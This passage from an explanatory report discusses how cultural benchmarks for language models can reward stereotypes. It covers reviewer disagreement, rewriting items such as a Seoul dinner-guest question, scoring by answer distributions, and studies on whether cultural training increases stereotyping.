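Three of the four reviewers agree with the answer key. But the item is about Seoul, and the two reviewers who live there disagree with each other. Of the other two, one is from a village and one relied on reputation. Recording only "accepted, 3 of 4" would omit these details.

For Macaron, three more local people per country answered every item in the local language without seeing the writers' answers. All three chose the same answer for 90.9% of the items on average, from 87.0% in South Africa to 94.8% in China. This is good evidence that the questions are clear and the facts are widely accepted, but not that the items avoid stereotypes, because three people can easily agree on a stereotype.

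Elsetohy and colleagues describe two ways of handling disagreement. According to the main text, when reviewers disagreed with the key, they discussed the item with its writers and the reviewers, and changed the key if the consensus was that the reviewers were right. According to the appendix, they accepted the majority's answer and then flagged the item for another look. The 29-year-old in Seoul could explain her answer in a discussion, but a majority vote would go against her.

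### Does "authentic" mean famous?

Macaron told its writers on a welcome page to "represent your culture authentically" and to draw on real traditions and practices meaningful to their community. Someone representing a whole country to strangers may well think of its emblems first. A Korean writer might choose kimchi over the convenience-store sandwich she had for lunch, even though the sandwich is just as authentic.

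The page also recommends translating names into the form that both local people and international visitors would recognise. This rule is about wording, not the choice of subject, but its examples include sushi, kimchi and the Eiffel Tower, and writers may take them as a hint about which subjects belong in the benchmark.

Other instructions should have the opposite effect, and they are better than the guidance most writers of cultural benchmarks get. The guidelines tell writers to prefer everyday knowledge to tourist facts and internet stereotypes, and to avoid trivia that most local people wouldn't know. They also ask for wrong options from the same culture, so that nobody can find the correct answer by eliminating foreign options.

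The templates may matter more than either set of instructions. The welcome page's example asks which of several foods is *not* originally from a given place. The correct answer is a foreign food among local ones, so a test-taker can find it by matching foods to countries, the shortcut that the rule about wrong options is meant to block. A careful writer could choose a food that most people wrongly believe is local, but the template doesn't require it.

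The 21 models averaged 92.5% on the easiest template, which asks where a friend with a given surname was probably born. A model can score well on that question by associating names with countries, and no instruction about authenticity can prevent this. A template that asks which local brand a middle-income person would probably use can draw much more on everyday life.

Elsetohy and colleagues didn't compare different instructions, so the effect of "authentically" is unknown. It would be simple to test by giving half of the writers the original sentence and the other half something like "Write about something you did or saw this month that a visitor wouldn't expect." If the famous-answer baseline were clearly higher for the first group, the original wording would be the cause.

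### A review form

Each reviewer should fill in the form alone, before any discussion.

**Before seeing the key**

1. How old are you, where did you grow up, and where have you lived since?
2. Does this question make sense where you live? If not, what is wrong with it?
3. Which of the options would you accept as correct? Choose as many as you like, or write your own answer.

**After seeing the key**

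4. Do you know this from your own life, from other people, or only by reputation?
5. Is it true today? Name any regions, generations or income groups for which it isn't.
6. Would someone who had never visited the country choose this answer? What would give it away?
7. Would you be comfortable reading the question and all of the options aloud to a foreign colleague? If not, which words bother you?

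**After reading the whole set**

8. What do the people in these items spend their time doing?
9. What did you do last week that none of the items mentions?

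## Repairing an item and reporting the scores

The first Min-jun item, which asks what he will take to a friend's dinner in Seoul, has three faults. Kimchi is the only option that matches the city, the other options come from other countries, and nothing in the story affects what he would bring. Changing only the options wouldn't fix the item. If they were kimchi, fruit, wine and cake, a guest in Seoul might bring any of them, so the story also has to give a reason for choosing one.

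### Rewriting the Min-jun item

In this version, the friend has made a request:

> Min-jun lives in Seoul and is going to a friend's dinner. The friend has asked him to bring a dessert. Which of these should he take? (A) kimchi (B) yakgwa (C) makgeolli (D) gimbap

All four options are ordinary in Seoul. Yakgwa are fried honey biscuits, makgeolli is a cloudy rice wine, and gimbap is rice and fillings rolled in seaweed. Choosing the correct answer, yakgwa, requires both reading the request and knowing something about Korean food. If the option were "honey biscuits", the item would test only reading.

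In the paired version, the friend asks for a vegetable side dish and kimchi is correct. A model that always chooses kimchi gets one of the two versions right. The writer can add versions in which the friend asks for a drink or a rice dish. Each option is then correct once, so a model that always picks the same option scores exactly 25% across the four versions. Each option also belongs to a different part of the meal, so none stands out as the only dessert among savoury dishes.

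Another version moves the story to Berlin and calls the guest Lukas, but keeps the options and the request for a dessert. The correct answer is still yakgwa. If a model chooses kimchi for Min-jun and yakgwa for Lukas, the Korean name or city probably led it to choose the famous food.

The repaired item can show only that a model knows what some common Korean foods are and can use this knowledge to meet a request. The housewarming item is better for testing whether a model knows what a guest owes a host. Someone from Seoul should also read every version, because they might object, for example, that yakgwa are more of a holiday sweet.

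### Results before and after the repair

Suppose a team repairs 200 items in this way and runs a model on them. All the figures in this table are invented.

| What the model sees | Original items, famous food correct | Repaired items, another food correct | Repaired items, famous food correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 27% | 21% | 40% |
| City and options | 95% | 10% | 70% |
| Full item | 98% | 81% | 93% |
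| Full item, another name and city | No defensible key | 86% | 92% |

On the original items, the model scores 98% with the story and 95% with just the city and the options, so the story adds only three points. The 98% score justifies the claim that the model can match famous foods to places. As expected, the model scores close to chance when it sees only the options.

The repaired versions are identical until the friend makes a request, so the model gives the same answers to both when the story is removed. In that case, it chooses the famous food 70% of the time. With the story, it answers correctly 81% of the time when the famous food is wrong, so the request must have changed most of its answers. This is reasonable evidence for the modest claim that the model knows the foods and uses the request.

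When the famous food is the wrong answer, the model gets ten more items right after the setting moves from Korea to Berlin. If 14 answers became right and four became wrong, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The Korean setting probably still leads the model to the famous food on a few items.

The fall from 98% to 81% doesn't measure how much the stereotype inflated the original score, because the repaired items also require different knowledge.

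### Keeping, rewriting, relabelling or deleting an item

People who adapt a benchmark to another country already make similar decisions. KoBBQ is a Korean adaptation of BBQ, the American test of social stereotypes. According to *BanglaBBQ* (2026), KoBBQ's developers kept some question templates, changed the target group in others, and removed the rest. They also wrote new Korean templates and ran a survey to verify which groups the stereotypes target.

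For cultural items, a team can also relabel an item, which means leaving it unchanged but counting it towards a different claim.

| Decision | When to choose it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Local reviewers accept the key, and a correct answer supports the claim | Occasional rechecking, because customs change |
| Relabel | The key is accurate, but the country's name is enough to find it | Fewer items for the stronger claim |
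| Rewrite | The subject is worth testing, but the story or options give away the key | New reviews and model runs, and no direct comparison with old scores |
| Delete | The question makes no sense locally, no wording would give it a defensible key, or it insults people without helping the measurement | Less coverage, perhaps unevenly across countries |

Relabelling takes the least work, since the team can recalculate the scores from existing answers. The original Min-jun item could stay in a section on well-known associations. Rewriting takes much more work, because four versions with five reviewers each require 20 reviews to replace a single item.

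Deleting items can distort the test. If a team deletes 30 of 40 Korean items and two of 40 British ones, the Korean score depends on only ten questions. Deleting every item that reviewers disagree about would also leave mostly customs that everyone knows. When the disagreement is between regions or generations, specifying the group in the question is often better than deleting the item.

### Over-correction

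If a team removes everything recognisably Korean from an item to avoid stereotypes, the item will no longer test knowledge of Korea. Kimchi is part of ordinary life in Seoul, and a model that avoided mentioning it would describe Korean food poorly.

Attempts to reduce bias in models have run into this problem. In *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of Japanese questions that differ in one sentence. In one pair, Sato and Suzuki are a couple, one man and one woman, and the question is which of them is the woman. In one version, Suzuki hit Sato, and the correct answer is "unknown". In the other, Sato celebrated the festival of *shichi-go-san* at three and seven, and the correct answer is Sato, because boys celebrate it at five.

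Yamamoto and colleagues gave ten models, all now old, four kinds of prompt meant to reduce bias. When a prompt reduced stereotyped answers, accuracy on the cultural questions tended to fall too, by as much as 75% of its original value. Accuracy on general commonsense questions usually changed little. But "unknown" is the correct answer to every stereotype question and to few of the cultural ones, so a model that only became more willing to answer "unknown" would produce the same pattern without losing any cultural knowledge.

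Always making the unusual answer correct is also a mistake, because a model can then beat chance by ruling out kimchi. Training on such items might also teach the model to reject kimchi when it is the right choice. Yamamoto and colleagues similarly advise against using their stereotype questions alone, because the answer never varies. Paired versions should therefore stay together when a team publishes, shortens or trains on a benchmark.

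### When several answers are reasonable

Some questions, such as what guests usually bring to dinner, need a different scoring method more than repair. Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCo*, score the distribution of a model's choices instead of marking one answer correct. They used a language model to remove the country from BLEnD's questions, and built a test of 304 items with answers from 12 places. One item asks what people usually have for breakfast and offers eggs (the answer for the United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (the United Kingdom). The model sees only the foods.

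For each place, Arora and colleagues divide the number of times a model chose its answer by the number of times that answer was available. They then scale the 12 rates so that they add up to 1:

share of place *c* = (chosen(*c*) / offered(*c*)) / sum of the same ratio over all 12 places

A model with no preference would choose each of the 12 places 8.3% of the time. On average, the six models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose the United Kingdom 18.2% of the time and the United States 17.0%. They chose Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria 3.0% of the time each. Since each question has four options, the models chose the British answer roughly half the time it was available.

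Arora and colleagues ran the same questions with more information:

| Added information | Result |
|---|---|
| The user's location | Models chose that place's answer 43–57% of the time |
| The location, and a request for something locally appropriate | 50–66% |
| One fact about each option, but no location | The distribution hardly changed |

Combining the location and the request worked better for places the models already favoured. In all six models, the gap between four favoured places and the three least favoured ones was wider than without any cultural information. Arora and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can't fix the bias.

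The method reveals a preference that a single accuracy score would hide, but equal shares are a questionable ideal. They come from a formula, not people's choices, and nothing about breakfast implies that Assam and China should have equal weight. Arora and colleagues call the four options equally valid but don't report checking this with people. People eat eggs and toast in many countries, so a model that chooses them may be choosing a common food rather than an American one.

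The results with added information also have other possible explanations. Arora and colleagues treat every failure to choose the local answer as resistance, but a model may not know which option is Northern Nigerian. The facts about each option don't indicate which place the user cares about, so a model has little reason to change its choice. The whole test is in English. Some published figures also conflict. For example, two tables give different values for how much the facts changed the distribution, though all the values are small.

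A better target would be a survey of the people the question is about. Suppose 100 people in Seoul say what they last took to a friend's dinner, and 40 say fruit, 30 drinks, 20 cake and 10 kimchi. A model answers 100 times, with 20 for fruit, 10 for drinks, none for cake and 70 for kimchi. These figures are invented too. Half the sum of the differences is a simple measure of the distance:

½ × (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.60) = 0.60

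So 60% of the model's answers would have to change from kimchi to something else to match the survey. This scoring suits a model that simulates a population, but it is less suitable for judging advice to one person, who probably wants a good suggestion every time.

### What to report

A single percentage can't show whether a model relied on famous details. For each country, a benchmark report should include:

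- **Split scores:** the score when the famous answer is the key and the score when it isn't, with the number of items in each group. For paired items, it should also give the share of pairs with both versions right.
- **Famous-answer baseline:** shown next to the model's score on the same items.
- **Partial-input scores:** the results from the options alone, the cultural detail with the options, and the item without the cultural detail.
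- **Reviewer disagreement:** how many people reviewed each item, how many rejected the key before any discussion, and why.
- **Population:** whose practice the key describes, and when. "Adults in Seoul, surveyed in 2026" is more useful than "Koreans".
- **Repairs:** which items the team rewrote, relabelled or deleted, and for what reason.

For the invented results above, a fair report would include the model's 93% score when the famous food was correct, its 81% score when it wasn't, and the 50% that always choosing the famous food would score. The average of 87% is accurate, but it doesn't show the 12-point difference.

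In the multiple-choice version of the test in *The Culture Within*, three models chose the documented custom 76–87% of the time when the question named the country. Their partial-input scores, with the country removed, were still 70–78%. Most of the score therefore didn't depend on knowing which country the question was about.

### Does training for cultural scores increase stereotyping?

The most direct test available found no increase. In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer local foods, names and places when a prompt calls for them. After "a representative Korean dessert drink", a model should prefer *sikhye*, a sweet rice drink, to espresso. After "alone at home, drinking", it should favour neither. With this training, the share of cases in which Llama 3.1 8B preferred the Western option fell from 36% to 15% when the prompt specified a culture, and rose from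 43% to 50% when it didn't.

They then ran the trained model on two tests of social stereotypes, where 50% means no preference for the stereotyped sentence. Its score went from 65.8% before training to 65.3% on CrowS-Pairs, and from 66.4% to 66.2% on StereoSet. This is weak evidence that cultural training is safe in general. It covers one small model, and neither test measures whether a model offers sikhye to every Korean. Blodgett and colleagues also found faults in nearly all the pairs they sampled from both tests.

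The training also included neutral prompts to prevent overuse of local options. When Lee and colleagues removed the objective that balances those prompts, the model favoured the Western option only 37% of the time on prompts that specified no culture. Training mainly on items where the local answer is right can therefore make a model favour local answers where they aren't called for.

*The Culture Within* provides stronger evidence of a side effect. It trained three models on good advice for situations in named countries. On new situations in those countries, the share of advice that matched the documented custom rose by 5 to 12 percentage points. But when the prompt stated a false custom, that share fell from 17–41% to 4–15%, so the models became more likely to repeat a false generalisation. Adding training examples that corrected false customs prevented this, but also made the models less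 likely to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario.

Training on survey answers can also make a model answer as if everyone were typical. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on answers to the World Values Survey from 14 countries. The models' answers became closer to those of the people they were imitating, but much less varied. The models chose the most common human answer 48–58% of the time, up from 39–42%, while people chose it 50% of the time. People gave an average of 3.6 different answers to a question, and the trained models gave only 1.1 to 1.7. The most common answer is often the best single guess about a stranger, so the models may still have had information about minorities that they didn't use. The study measured values such as trust and religious attendance, not stereotypes about food or customs.

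Selecting a model by its cultural score differs from training it. Across the ten models that Yamamoto and colleagues tested, cultural accuracy and stereotyping were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of about 0.19. The most accurate model, from DeepSeek, gave fewer stereotyped answers than most of the larger models, but the second and third most accurate were among the three that gave the most. Ten old models, several of them closely related, are too few to settle whether accuracy and stereotyping are linked.

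A model's answers can become more local without becoming more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues tried two ways of making answers more local, naming the country in the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Texts produced by the second method were as varied as those written without a country name, and a language model judged them less stereotyped than those written with the country named. Similarly, in the taarof experiments, training improved replies both where the custom fitted and where it didn't.

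None of these studies, and apparently no others, trained one copy of a model on items with famous keys and another on balanced items, then compared how often each stereotyped people in ordinary conversations. The claim that stereotyped benchmarks make models stereotype people more therefore remains untested.
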